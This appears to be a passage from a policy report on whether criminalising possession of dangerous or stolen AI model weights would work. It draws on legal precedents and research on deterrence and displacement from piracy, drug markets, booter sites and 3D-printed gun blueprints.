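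For stolen weights, a closer precedent is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that began in 2018. MIT Technology Review identified 148 people charged under it and found that nearly 90% were of Chinese heritage. Some of the cases had little to do with spying and concerned scientists' failure to disclose links to Chinese universities, another example of a substitute charge. The department ended the programme in 2022, saying that it had found no bias in the prosecutions but that the approach had created a harmful perception of bias. Since China does try to obtain American technology, nobody knows what share of defendants would have been of Chinese heritage under an unbiased programme. A law against possessing stolen frontier weights would raise the same suspicion of bias, and prosecutors would find it equally hard to dispel.

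### Offences that reach researchers and the curious

Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 is probably the closest existing law to a ban on possessing dangerous weights. It criminalizes collecting or possessing information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, such as bomb-making instructions, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. Prosecutors must prove that the accused knew they had the document and knew what kind of information it contained, but not that they had any terrorist purpose.

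The accused can offer a reasonable excuse, but the House of Lords interpreted this defence strictly in *R v G* (2009). G, a prisoner with schizophrenia, had collected material on explosives and said he did it to annoy the prison staff. The judges accepted that this might be true but held that it was no excuse, because an excuse has to be objectively reasonable. On that reasoning, someone who downloads a banned model to impress friends would be guilty even if the court believed them. In 2019 Parliament clarified that the defence covers journalism and academic research.

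That came too late for Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at Nottingham University. In 2008 he downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual from a US government website for his research and sent it to a friend on the university's staff to print. Police arrested both men and held them for nearly a week. Sabir had a good excuse, but an excuse is a defence at trial, and it did not prevent his detention. Neither man was ever charged over the manual, and in 2011 the police paid Sabir £20,000.

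Laws on hacking tools depend more on purpose. Germany's section 202c, enacted in 2007, punishes people who prepare a hacking offence by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. Security specialists feared that it would make criminals of them, since they use the same programs as attackers. A company director, a professor and a Linux user challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which dismissed their complaints in 2009 because, properly read, the law did not threaten them. The court held that the program's maker must have designed or altered it with criminal use in mind, and that the holder must be preparing an offence. The law does not cover a program merely because it is suitable for crime.

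The ruling calmed the worst fears, but German researchers still wanted a statute to protect them. In November 2024 the justice ministry published a draft law that would have exempted people who break into a system to find and report a flaw. The government collapsed that week, and parliament never passed it.

Britain's equivalent is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. It covers people who obtain a tool in order to hack, and also anyone who supplies one "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking. Someone who publishes a good security tool knows that some users will misuse it, and so does anyone who uploads a model that can write exploits. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service narrows the offence by telling prosecutors to consider, for example, whether many people use the tool for legitimate purposes.

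Two American cases began with biological material. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents arrived, and Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it. Prosecutors brought 69 charges, many about his research contracts. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of most of the other charges concerning plague. It convicted him on 47 counts, three for an unlicensed shipment of plague samples to Tanzania and 44 over money. He went to prison for two years.

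Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, made installations about biotechnology. When his wife died of heart failure in May 2004, he called emergency services, and the police who came noticed his petri dishes, which held harmless bacteria. Federal investigators looked into bioweapons charges, but a grand jury indicted him only for mail and wire fraud, over how a geneticist had obtained $256 worth of bacteria for him. A judge threw out the case in 2008.

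Neither man was convicted of possessing anything dangerous. In both cases, investigators started with a frightening object and ended up with a charge about paperwork. A possession offence with clear rules might have let the FBI establish within a day that Kurtz's bacteria were legal, but a broad ban would have given prosecutors an easier charge than fraud.

### Has research actually suffered?

Some of the harm is documented. Michael Rossberg, a German developer, led KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, until July 2007, when he left because of section 202c and handed the project to someone else. Butler lost his career, and other scientists saw it happen. British universities have adopted procedures for storing extremist material on central servers instead of students' laptops, which makes research safer but slower.

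The best measurement of how possession rules affect research comes from work on dangerous pathogens in the United States, where Congress tightened the rules after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2010 M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues examined papers on anthrax and Ebola. They found no general collapse in the number published, but each million dollars of funding produced a fifth to a half as many papers as before. The rules may account for only part of that decline, because funding also rose quickly in those years, which tends to bring in less productive projects. The study also can't separate the effect of the fear of prison from that of the cost of better locks and background checks.

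Much of the other evidence concerns what people fear. In a 2020 survey for CyberUp, a campaign to reform the Computer Misuse Act, 80% of British security professionals said they worried about breaking the law when looking for flaws. The campaign had an interest in that result. In Butler's case, the heads of two US national academies warned the attorney general that the prosecution could discourage scientists from research against bioterrorism. Neither the survey result nor the warning shows that anyone abandoned their research. But research that nobody starts goes unrecorded, so the recorded cases probably understate the problem.

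### Could rules for prosecutors prevent abuse?

Supporters of a possession offence can reply that the law need not leave every decision to individual police officers. Prosecutors could follow published guidelines, the law could require a senior official to approve each case, and a safe harbour could exempt named people or purposes.

Requiring prosecutors' approval gives suspects only limited protection. Prosecutions under section 58 need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service in England and Wales, but Josh Walker still stood trial. Consent also comes after the arrest and the search, which are what harmed Sabir. The requirement may stop other weak cases, but nobody outside the service sees the ones that are turned down.

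Guidelines have been better at reducing the number of cases than at making them fairer. Police in New York City made about 50,000 arrests for low-level marijuana possession in 2011. After the police department and some of the city's prosecutors changed their policies, the total fell below 20,000 in 2017. Yet about 86% of the people arrested that year were Black or Hispanic, nearly the same share as before.

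In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. There is little evidence of the policy's effect, partly because such prosecutions were already rare. It gives researchers no rights in court and doesn't bind state prosecutors, and a later attorney general can withdraw it. German prosecutors also seem to have left security professionals alone under section 202c. In 2008 the editor of the computer magazine iX reported himself for distributing a disc of hacking tools with an issue, and prosecutors declined to pursue him.

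A safe harbour written into the statute is more dependable, because the accused can rely on it in court. For weights, its value would depend on how quickly an officer could check that someone qualified. A security researcher whose company appears on a register could prove it with a phone call. A hobbyist who finds flaws in open-source software may do equally useful work, but would have to persuade the officer, possibly after the police had taken the computer.

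## Would the threat of punishment reduce the number of holders?

The threat of punishment would probably reduce the number of holders, but mostly among the people who pose the least danger. Companies would delete a banned model because they have a lot to lose, and many hobbyists would do the same, at least while they thought the police were serious. Criminals and foreign governments would be much less likely to delete it. Nobody seems to have tested this with model weights, so the closest evidence comes from copied music, where new laws changed behaviour quickly, but in at least one country the change lasted only about six months.

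### The standard model

Economists usually analyse deterrence with a model that Gary Becker published in 1968. A person compares the gain from a crime with the expected loss, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by the harm it would do them, and refrains if the expected loss is larger. Suppose again that the police charge one holder in 2,000 each year. If the lost liberty, income and reputation from a charge are equivalent to losing $200,000, the expected loss is $100 a year. On Becker's model, a hobbyist who values the banned weights at $50 a year would delete them, but a gang that expects to steal $1 million with them would keep them.

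What counts is how much better the banned thing is than its substitutes. Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014), in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, built this into a model of illegal file sharing. In their model, someone who has already received a warning stops if

u − u_N ≤ kPF

Here u is the value of carrying on, u_N is the value of using only sources that the authorities don't monitor, P is the actual chance of detection and F is the penalty. The factor k measures how far the person misjudges the risk, so someone with a k of 2 thinks detection is twice as likely as it is. If a legal model is nearly as good as the banned one, the left side is small and even a weak threat may be enough. But governments would most want to ban models with abilities that no legal model has, and people would gain most from keeping those models.

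The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who reviewed the research in 2013 and again a few years later, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment (Nagin, in *Deterrence*). One explanation is that people can lose their job and friends after an arrest, whatever the sentence. The evidence is therefore against trying to save money on policing by threatening enormous sentences, which would work in Becker's formula because doubling the punishment deters as much as doubling the chance of it.

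Nagin relies most on five studies. In a randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even a short stay. In California, people one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who were further from one, a modest effect for such a severe penalty. Two other studies looked at young people who became old enough for the adult courts, which punish more harshly. One found no detectable fall in offending at 18 in Florida. In the other, young men thought their chance of jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing. The fifth study, on guns, also found no effect.

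A later review by NSI (2024), a research firm that works on US defence questions, also ranks certainty as the strongest deterrent, followed by speed and then severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, which researchers have rarely measured. The US Justice Department's National Institute of Justice, summarising Nagin's 2013 review, warns that even very harsh punishment deters poorly if criminals see only a slim chance of being caught. Someone who keeps a banned model on a drive in a drawer would think getting caught unlikely.

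Creating an offence could still deter some people from holding the weights. Most of these studies measure the effect of making an existing punishment harsher, and Nagin thinks the first part of a sentence deters much more than later additions do. Making a legal thing illegal is a bigger change than raising a maximum sentence from two years to ten. The studies also mostly concern street crime, and a company's lawyers may respond to a new law quite differently from a young car thief.

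### What happened with copied music

Music files are a good comparison because copies are perfect, nearly free and easy to hide, and millions of otherwise law-abiding people had them.

In September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America began suing individuals who shared songs online. Its first wave of lawsuits named 261 people, or roughly one in every 134,000 American downloaders. Even so, the share of internet users who told the Pew research centre that they downloaded music fell from 29% in the spring to 14% later in the year, according to Internet News' *RIAA Lawsuits Chilling Illegal Downloads*. Some people had probably kept downloading but stopped admitting it to telephone interviewers. Data on the software people ran showed that use of KaZaa, the leading file-sharing program, fell only 15% over a year, although use of Grokster, a smaller rival, fell 59%.

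In *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006) observed what people shared, so they didn't have to rely on honest answers. They tracked 2,056 KaZaa users, chosen from 6,000 of the most active, during 2003 and 2004. Users shared less after the legal threats, and heavy sharers responded much more than light sharers, which makes sense because the industry had said it would go after the biggest sharers. But plenty of music remained available, because a few people can supply everybody else. The study also measured sharing rather than possession, and users who stopped sharing songs could still keep them.

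Sweden offers a cleaner test. From 1 April 2009, copyright owners there could ask a court to make an internet provider reveal who was behind an address used for illegal sharing. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010) reports that Swedish internet traffic fell by 40% overnight. The study compared Sweden with Norway and Finland to separate the law's effect from seasonal changes. Its final version, *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014), estimates that the law reduced traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% over six months. After that, the effects almost disappeared.

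Weak enforcement is the likely reason. In the first version of their study, Adermon and Liang report that only a few copyright owners had gone to court, appeals had held up all of their cases, and nobody had been convicted. Several internet providers had also said they would destroy the records needed to identify their customers. The Local's *Anti-piracy law has little effect on internet use* (2010) found that traffic had rebounded strongly by the law's first anniversary. People seem to have overestimated the risk at first, then lowered their estimate when they saw nothing happen.

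Six months of deterrence might be more useful for weights than it was for music, because a popular song stays popular for years, while free models may catch up with a stolen frontier model in three to ten months. A law that frightened people for half a year could therefore cover much of the period in which the stolen model was unusually dangerous. For the same reason, the government would have to bring its first cases quickly. However, because traffic measures only copying, the Swedish results suggest that a ban could slow the spread of a new model, but they don't show that people would delete copies they already have.

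Researchers disagree about the effect of France's 2009 anti-piracy law, known as HADOPI after the agency that enforced it. The law provided for two warnings to people caught sharing copyrighted files. After a third detection, the agency could refer the case to a court. In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (2014), Danaher, Smith and colleagues compared iTunes music sales in France with those in five other European countries from July 2008 to May 2011. They estimate that the law raised French sales by 22–25%. The increase was about 30% for the most pirated types of music and 7% for the least pirated, which suggests that the extra sales came from former pirates.

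The increase began in spring 2009, when parliament was debating the law and newspapers were covering it heavily. The agency sent its first warnings more than a year later and had punished nobody by the end of the study. The effect may have faded slightly over the two years, but the data were too noisy to tell. The record industry's international trade body paid Danaher to present the results, although the research was independent.

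Arnold and colleagues doubt that fear of punishment explains much of the rise in French music sales. In May 2012 they surveyed 2,000 French internet users, who on average put the chance of detection at 36%. People who gave higher estimates were slightly less likely to use the monitored networks, but raising a person's estimate by ten percentage points would have reduced their chance of using them by only about one point. Even that link disappeared once the analysis allowed for the possibility that pirates' own experience shapes their view of the risk. They think sales rose because the publicity taught people about legal ways to buy music.

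Their survey has weaknesses too. It relied on people admitting to piracy, and the adjustment depends on a debatable assumption about why some people wrongly thought the agency monitored files swapped offline. Everyone surveyed was living under the law, so the survey can't show how much piracy there would have been without it. Still, it is hard to credit punishment itself for any drop in piracy, because the agency had sent 2.4 million first warnings, and by December 2013 only 54 cases had led to legal action. A ban on a popular model might similarly owe much of its success to publicity and a good legal alternative.

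### Warnings at the point of download

A warning at the right moment can put some people off at almost no cost. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, set up a fake website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, which they used as a stand-in for child abuse images. They randomly assigned 419 people who tried to visit it to see one of four warnings or none. Of those who saw no warning, 27% turned back before entering, compared with between 38% and 52% of those who saw one, depending on the message. The most effective messages said that the police could trace the visitor's internet address or that the material might be illegal. Messages about harm to viewers or victims worked less well.

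A second experiment, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, involved 528 men aged 18 to 32. This time the fake site offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Of the men who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter, compared with 43% of those who read that sharing images of under-18s was illegal and 38% of those who also saw an animation.

Random assignment makes these the most convincing studies of how a legal threat affects people looking for files. But they measured one click on one site, and someone who turned back may have gone elsewhere later. Evidence from real websites is consistent with their results. IWF's *reThink Chatbot evaluation* describes a warning and chatbot that Pornhub displayed 2.8 million times to British users who searched for abuse images between March 2022 and August 2023. Independent researchers found that the number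 of these searches on the site fell.

If a government banned a published model, a hosting site could email everyone who had downloaded it while logged in and tell them to delete it. The threat of punishment cannot deter people who have not heard of the ban, and the email would reach some of them. Anyone who read the email and kept the model would also find it harder to claim ignorance in court.

### Drugs and guns

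Drug and gun laws do punish possession itself, but most of the research on them measures deaths or shootings.

In July 2001 Portugal stopped treating possession of up to about ten days' supply of any drug as a crime. Possession remained illegal, and local panels could impose fines or refer people to treatment. If fear of a criminal record had been deterring many people, drug use should have risen sharply. In national surveys, the share of adults who had used an illegal drug in the past year was 3.4% in 2001 and 3.7% in 2007. The share who had ever used one rose more, from 7.8% to 12%. HIV infections among people who inject drugs later fell sharply, but Portugal had expanded treatment at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to the change in criminal law. The surveys are a better measure of possession than the health figures, since people who use a drug have normally possessed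 it.

Oregon replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs with a $100 ticket in February 2021. The economist Noah Spencer estimated that this caused 182 extra overdose deaths that year. Michael Zoorob and colleagues found no link between the change and overdose deaths once they accounted for the spread of fentanyl, a very strong opioid that reached Oregon's drug supply at about the same time. Zoorob's explanation is plausible. But both studies measured deaths, which fentanyl can increase even if the number of users stays the same, so neither shows whether more people had drugs. Oregon made possession a crime again in September 2024. Overdose deaths were already falling across the United States by then, so it is hard to tell what the reversal achieved.

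Drug users may also be harder to deter than people who possess AI models. An addicted person has a powerful reason to keep buying, while a hobbyist can delete a model and switch to another the same day. But a drug user has to risk a new purchase every few days, while someone who keeps a model only has to obtain it once.

Evidence from gun enforcement supports Nagin's view of certainty. Under Project Exile, prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, moved cases against felons with guns to the federal courts, where sentences were much longer. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared Richmond's gun homicides with those in cities that had followed similar trends, and adult homicide arrests with juvenile ones. Nagin reports that they found no apparent deterrent effect. Extra patrols have a better record. In Kansas City, officers spent 29 weeks in 1992 and 1993 looking for illegal guns in one district.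 They found 65% more guns than in the previous 29 weeks, and gun crime fell by 49%, while it barely changed in a comparison district. That test covered only one district, but Christopher Koper and Evan Mayo-Wilson later reviewed seven tests of such patrols and found less gun crime in six.

These studies measure crimes and seizures, not how many people owned guns. Some people may have kept their guns but left them at home, which would still have prevented shootings in the street. The threat of punishment could not reduce harm from weights in this way, because a file never needs to leave the house and police patrols cannot detect it.

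New Zealand's gun ban is a closer parallel to a ban on published weights, because people had bought the guns legally. After the Christchurch mosque shootings of 2019, the government banned most semi-automatic guns and offered to pay owners for them. Owners handed in about 56,000 by the end of that year. Estimates of how many there had been ranged from 55,000 to 240,000, so the share surrendered could have been anywhere from less than a quarter to nearly all. A government that banned a model would know even less about compliance, because it couldn't count the files that people deleted at home.

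### An invented example

Suppose 100,000 people have a dangerous model and 1,000 of them are malicious. Suppose also that a ban persuades 80% of the non-malicious holders to delete it, but only 10% of the malicious ones. These numbers are invented, but Becker's model would predict such a gap if malicious holders have more to gain.

| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious holders | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
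| Other holders | 99,000 | 19,800 | −80% |
| All holders | 100,000 | 20,700 | −79% |
| Malicious share of holders | 1% | 4.3% | |

A minister could truthfully announce that the ban had cut the number of holders by 79%, even though the number of malicious holders had fallen by only 10%. Malicious people would then make up a larger share of holders, which is not a harm in itself and could help the police. If the police charged 250 holders a year at random, they would catch about 11 malicious people, up from two or three before the number of holders fell. Each remaining holder's yearly chance of being charged would rise from 0.25% to 1.2%. But the police don't choose at random, and malicious holders would probably hide their files better than the rest.

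The value of losing 100 malicious holders depends on the type of harm. If all malicious holders commit similar amounts of fraud, the ban reduces fraud by about 10%, which is worthwhile. For a catastrophe that one person could cause, the risk is the chance that at least one holder succeeds. If each malicious holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, independently of the others, the ban reduces the yearly risk from 9.5% to 8.6%. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, the risk is above 99.9% with or without the ban. A law that works by persuading most people is unsuitable when even one remaining malicious holder is that dangerous.

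The ban could do more good than these figures suggest if malicious holders depend on harmless ones. Volunteers host copies, compress models to run on cheaper machines, fix bugs and answer beginners' questions. If most of them stop, a skilled gang will still get the models working, but a teenager who wants to try some hacking may give up. Among malicious holders, casual offenders like this are probably the easiest for a ban to deter.

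The ban could also do less good, because some of the 79,200 harmless people who deleted the model were using it for defence. Suppose 2,000 of them were security researchers who used it to find and fix software flaws. The ban would then have removed 20 defenders for every attacker, and attacks could become more successful even though there were fewer attackers. This is a serious objection to banning a hacking model outright. It matters much less for a model whose special ability is helping people make biological weapons, since few people need that ability for defence.

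### Who would delete the file?

Companies would be the most likely to comply. An employee, a customer or an auditor could report them, and if charged they could lose contracts and insurance as well as face a fine. Most also have other models to turn to, as DoorDash told Congress it did. A company offered a stolen frontier model would have even more reason to refuse, because its staff might recognise it. The bigger danger is that companies would comply too much, since a cautious legal department might delete every model of uncertain origin, including many legal ones.

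Many hobbyists would delete a banned model after a clear warning, particularly if a similar one were legal, but the Swedish experience suggests that some would download it again once they saw that nobody was being charged. Others would keep it on principle. Opposition to Sweden's file-sharing law helped the Pirate Party win 7% of the national vote in the European elections two months after the law took effect. A ban on a popular model could easily provoke a similar reaction among programmers, who would also be best able to hide a copy.

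Criminals who already risk years in prison for fraud or hacking have little reason to fear a few more for possession. Many also live in countries that won't extradite them. But the California study suggests that a severe enough threat can influence even repeat offenders, so some might respond. People who sell criminal fine-tunes may be easier to deter, because they have to advertise to strangers and are therefore more likely to get caught. Buyers may decide that a legal model is good enough for writing scam emails.

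The threat of punishment would hardly deter foreign governments. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. An intelligence agency that has stolen a frontier model would not delete it just because another country made possession a crime. Charges might discourage some of its contractors who want to travel or work abroad, but the agency would still have the weights.

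## Where would holders and activity move instead?

Most law-abiding holders would probably switch to a legal model. People determined to use the banned one could get it from foreign websites or private channels, or pay someone abroad to run it for them. Activity on online drug markets and paid cyberattack sites has usually recovered within a few weeks or months of police action. A ban on one model might do no better, but a few months of reduced use could matter a lot for a stolen frontier model, since free models would probably match it within a year.

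### How displacement works and how to measure it

Displacement is the movement of a banned activity to another place, method, product or group of people. If police patrol a street corner, a drug dealer there can move to the next corner, take orders by phone or sell a different drug. If they arrest him, another dealer can take over. But offenders rarely know how far a crackdown extends, so some stop even where nobody is looking for them, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

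Movement between places is the easiest kind to measure. Researchers compare the area that police targeted (A) with a surrounding buffer zone (B) and a more distant control area (C). In 2003 the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed this measure, where 0 means before the crackdown and 1 means after it:

(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area, rise from 100 to 110 in the buffer and stay at 1,000 in the control area. The result is −0.25, which means a quarter of the prevented burglaries moved to the buffer. When crime in the target area has fallen, a positive result indicates a diffusion of benefits, and a result below −1 means the crackdown made things worse overall.

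Researchers detect changes of method or product by counting the likely substitutes, and they track where people move by following individuals, or at least their usernames. Both approaches miss anyone who moves somewhere the researchers didn't look.

Displacement is less common than sceptics of enforcement tend to assume. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects and found displacement in 26% of their observations and benefits spreading beyond the project's targets in 27%. But many of those projects dealt with crimes like burglary, where moving takes some effort, whereas downloading a file from another country takes almost none.

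### Relaxed policing in one London borough

In July 2001, police in Lambeth stopped arresting people for having small amounts of cannabis. Officers confiscated the drug and gave a warning, but still recorded an offence. The scheme ended a year later. Adda, McConnell and Rasul (2014), in *Crime and the Depenalization of Cannabis Possession*, compared monthly crime figures for Lambeth with those for London's other boroughs from 1998 to early 2006. During the scheme, cannabis offences rose about 29% more in Lambeth than in the other boroughs. From before the scheme to the years after it ended, they rose about 61% more.

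Adda and colleagues think an important reason for the increase was that users from other boroughs came to Lambeth to buy cannabis. The sharpest increase began after six months, when the police announced they would extend the scheme, so people may have changed their habits only once it looked permanent.

These figures count recorded offences, which also depend on how officers behave. A warning takes much less time than an arrest, so officers may have recorded cases they would once have ignored. Drug Policy Facts' *Low Priority Cannabis Violations* quotes an evaluation for the local police commander, which found that officers recorded 35% more possession offences in the first six months than in the same months of 2000. Adda and colleagues doubt that more recording explains the whole increase, partly because the sharpest rise came so late.

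A country that banned a set of weights would be like the London boroughs that had a more lenient neighbour. Adda and colleagues simulated the lenient policy across all of London and found that it removed the reason to travel. Similarly, a ban on weights would cause less movement abroad if the main countries that host models adopted it together.

Lambeth also shows that enforcing a possession law can take police time away from other crimes. When police spent less time on cannabis, they made more progress against other crimes, and non-drug crime eventually fell by 9.4% relative to the rest of London. But the change also lowered house prices, especially where the drug trade was busiest, which suggests that residents disliked the overall result.

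### When police close online drug markets

Online drug markets are closer to model-sharing sites, because sellers can switch markets without leaving home. After the FBI closed the first big market, Silk Road, in October 2013, the number of sellers on one rival doubled within six weeks and the number on another more than quadrupled.

In November 2014 police in the United States and Europe closed several more markets in Operation Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed five large markets for 62 weeks, including three that police closed. Among dealers who sold only on those three, 6% were selling under a recognisable name on the two that stayed open four weeks later, and 8% after 12 weeks. Fewer new dealers joined the two open markets, and sales there fell. This looks like a diffusion of benefits, in which a crackdown also reduces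 activity that police didn't target.

The effect didn't last. The number of active dealers nearly recovered within a month, and sales fell for about nine weeks before climbing to roughly twice their earlier level. Prices never rose, so the dealers who stayed apparently didn't charge more for the extra risk. Buyers responded by buying from fewer dealers, presumably ones they trusted.

The low migration figures don't show that 92% of the dealers gave up. Some may have changed their names, moved to smaller markets or sold in person. The software that collected the data also often missed pages. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covered 39 markets and found a drop of 627 sellers after Onymous and a larger drop, of 910, after the biggest remaining market, Evolution, closed. Evolution closed because its administrators disappeared with their customers'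 money, not because of police action, so the loss of a trusted meeting place may reduce the number of sellers as much as fear of arrest does.

Police tried to destroy that trust in Operation Bayonet. In July 2017 the FBI closed AlphaBay, then the largest market, without announcing it. Many users fled to Hansa, which Dutch police had secretly taken over. The Dutch ran it for 27 days, switched off the encryption of private messages and collected customers' addresses before shutting it down.

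van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked at the 220 sellers who joined the next leading market, Dream Market, that July and August. About half had come from AlphaBay, 2% from Hansa alone and 8% from both. The other 40% had no traceable history, and some of them were probably old dealers who had abandoned their reputations and started again. Of the sellers with a known past, a third had changed their username, their encryption key or both.

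van Wegberg and Verburgh conclude that the covert takeover disrupted sellers more than an ordinary closure does. That is plausible, but Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so few sellers would have come from it in any case. Closures have not stopped new markets from growing large. Archetyp had more than half a million users when European police shut it in June 2025, in what Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market* calls the latest in a series of such operations.

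### What worked against paid attack sites

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites known as booters sell these attacks for as little as $10 to $20 a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues compared the number of attacks each week with the number expected from the season and the long-term trend, then checked whether the drops coincided with police action.

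| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its section for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

News of prison sentences had no consistent effect. Collier and colleagues think the effects of the broader actions lasted longer because customers struggled to find any working site, whereas after the Webstresser seizure they could soon switch to another.

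An advertising campaign was perhaps the most cost-effective measure. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google ads warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. The ads seem to have discouraged new customers, many of whom had thought booters were legal, but attacks on British targets began growing again within a few months of the campaign's end.

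Later seizures had a weaker effect. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a December 2022 operation that seized 49 web addresses. Over half of the sites returned under new addresses, typically within a day. Attacks fell by 20–40% for at most six weeks, and some of that fall may have been the usual Christmas dip. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect.

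But the sites that returned attracted 80–90% fewer visits than before. Most of their customers were not skilled criminals, and only about 2% of visits to the seized addresses came through a proxy that would hide the visitor's location. An earlier study, cited by Collier and colleagues, found that after PayPal cut off a booter called vDOS, only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Small obstacles can therefore stop many casual users, even when determined ones get round them easily.

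Customers of booters and drug markets have to come back each time they want something, so closing a site affects everyone who uses it. Somebody who has already downloaded a model doesn't need the website again, so closing a hosting site could slow the arrival of new holders but would do little about existing ones. The precedent from file piracy is also less encouraging. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni describe an earlier study which found that police raids on groups releasing pirated films, games and software had no significant effect on the number of active groups or the number of files they released.

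### Blueprints for printed guns

Blueprints for 3D-printed guns are probably the closest precedent for banning a dangerous file. In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published plans for a plastic pistol, the Liberator. Within days the US State Department ordered the group to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites.

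New South Wales made it a crime in 2015 to possess a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the holder meant to make a gun, though holders have a defence if they prove they did not know about the file and could not reasonably have known. The offence also covers a blueprint that a person controls on somebody else's computer, even one outside the state, so a holder who moves the file to a foreign server but keeps control of it is still committing the crime.

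Canada's offence, which dates from December 2023, is narrower. It applies to people who possess such files in order to make or traffic guns, and carries up to ten years in prison. American states have mostly targeted distribution. New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to distribute the files to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer, and California expanded civil liability for distributing them in 2025. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed penalties for possession as well.

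Reported prosecutions for possessing gun blueprints seem mostly to involve people who had also printed guns or parts. In an early New South Wales case, police arrested a Sydney man, Sicen Sun, in 2017 after he advertised a printed gun online, and charged him over both the guns and the blueprints. The offence may be useful in such cases, for example if someone has printed only half a gun. But these cases are little evidence that police can find people who have only the file.

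No study appears to have tested whether these laws made blueprints harder to get. Public evidence suggests they did not, at least for anyone willing to search. In 2020, five years after the New South Wales law, a designer in Germany released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that people can build without buying any parts regulated under European law. Police have since found examples in several countries, including Australia. The design avoids controls on both gun parts and finished guns, so it shows displacement of both method and product.

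A blueprint is also harder to use than to download. The maker needs a printer, some metalwork and ammunition, and each gives police another chance to notice. Someone with banned weights needs computing power, but can rent it in minutes.

### Where holders of weights could go

If Hugging Face removes a model, the obvious alternative is a foreign host. A user could download the model from a Chinese site, but would commit the offence as soon as the file reached their computer. Keeping it on a rented server abroad might not avoid the offence either, because controlling it remotely can still be constructive possession. The foreign server mainly makes the offence harder to detect.

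Members of an encrypted chat group can share a model without a public download page, but a newcomer has to find the group and trust whoever supplies the file, who may have tampered with it or be an undercover officer. As in the drug markets, people would probably turn to a few sources they trusted, which would exclude some beginners.

People can avoid possession by using a model that somebody else runs abroad, which may be the most important gap in the offence. However, the operator can read requests and keep records, so a careful criminal might prefer to hold the file. Police could also run such services themselves. Before the 2022 seizures of booters (sites that sell denial-of-service attacks), the National Crime Agency set up fake ones, which attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, and warned people who registered.

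The easiest substitute for a banned model is a legal one of nearly equal ability. This switch is harmless when ordinary users make it, and a company that replaces a banned hacking model with a weaker one that still writes good code has done what the ban intended. But the ban achieves very little if a ransomware gang also switches and the weaker model is good enough to break into hospitals.

Finally, before deleting the banned model, a holder could distil it by training a new model on its outputs. This would probably defeat a law based on descent. The new model would usually be weaker than the original, and training it takes money and skill. But a person who holds the weights can generate as many training examples as they can afford to compute, without a developer noticing and cutting them off.

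### How long would a ban on one model matter?

A ban on a single model loses most of its value once people can freely download another that is equally dangerous. For stolen weights, suppose that an open model catches up g months after the developer releases the closed one, thieves take the weights a months after that release, and the government needs d months to ban them. The useful life of the ban, in months, is then

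g − a − d

Current estimates of g, the gap between open and closed models, range from roughly three to ten months. If g is six months and d is half a month, a ban on weights stolen on release day would matter for five and a half months. If the weights were stolen four months after release, the ban would matter for only six weeks. If they were stolen three months before release, a would be −3 and the ban would matter for eight and a half months. If the developer took months to notice the theft, most of that time could be lost.

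These figures are rough because g comes from average test scores. Open models could take longer to match a particular dangerous ability, especially if their developers tried to leave it out.

A ban on a published model could stay useful for less time, because the closest substitute is another open model. GLM-5.4, for example, followed GLM-5.3 within a few months, so a ban on GLM-5.3 alone would become much less useful once Zhipu published the newer weights. The government could ban each successor as it appeared, which would keep dangerous models away from people who obey the law, but a criminal who was already breaking it could download the newest one from abroad.

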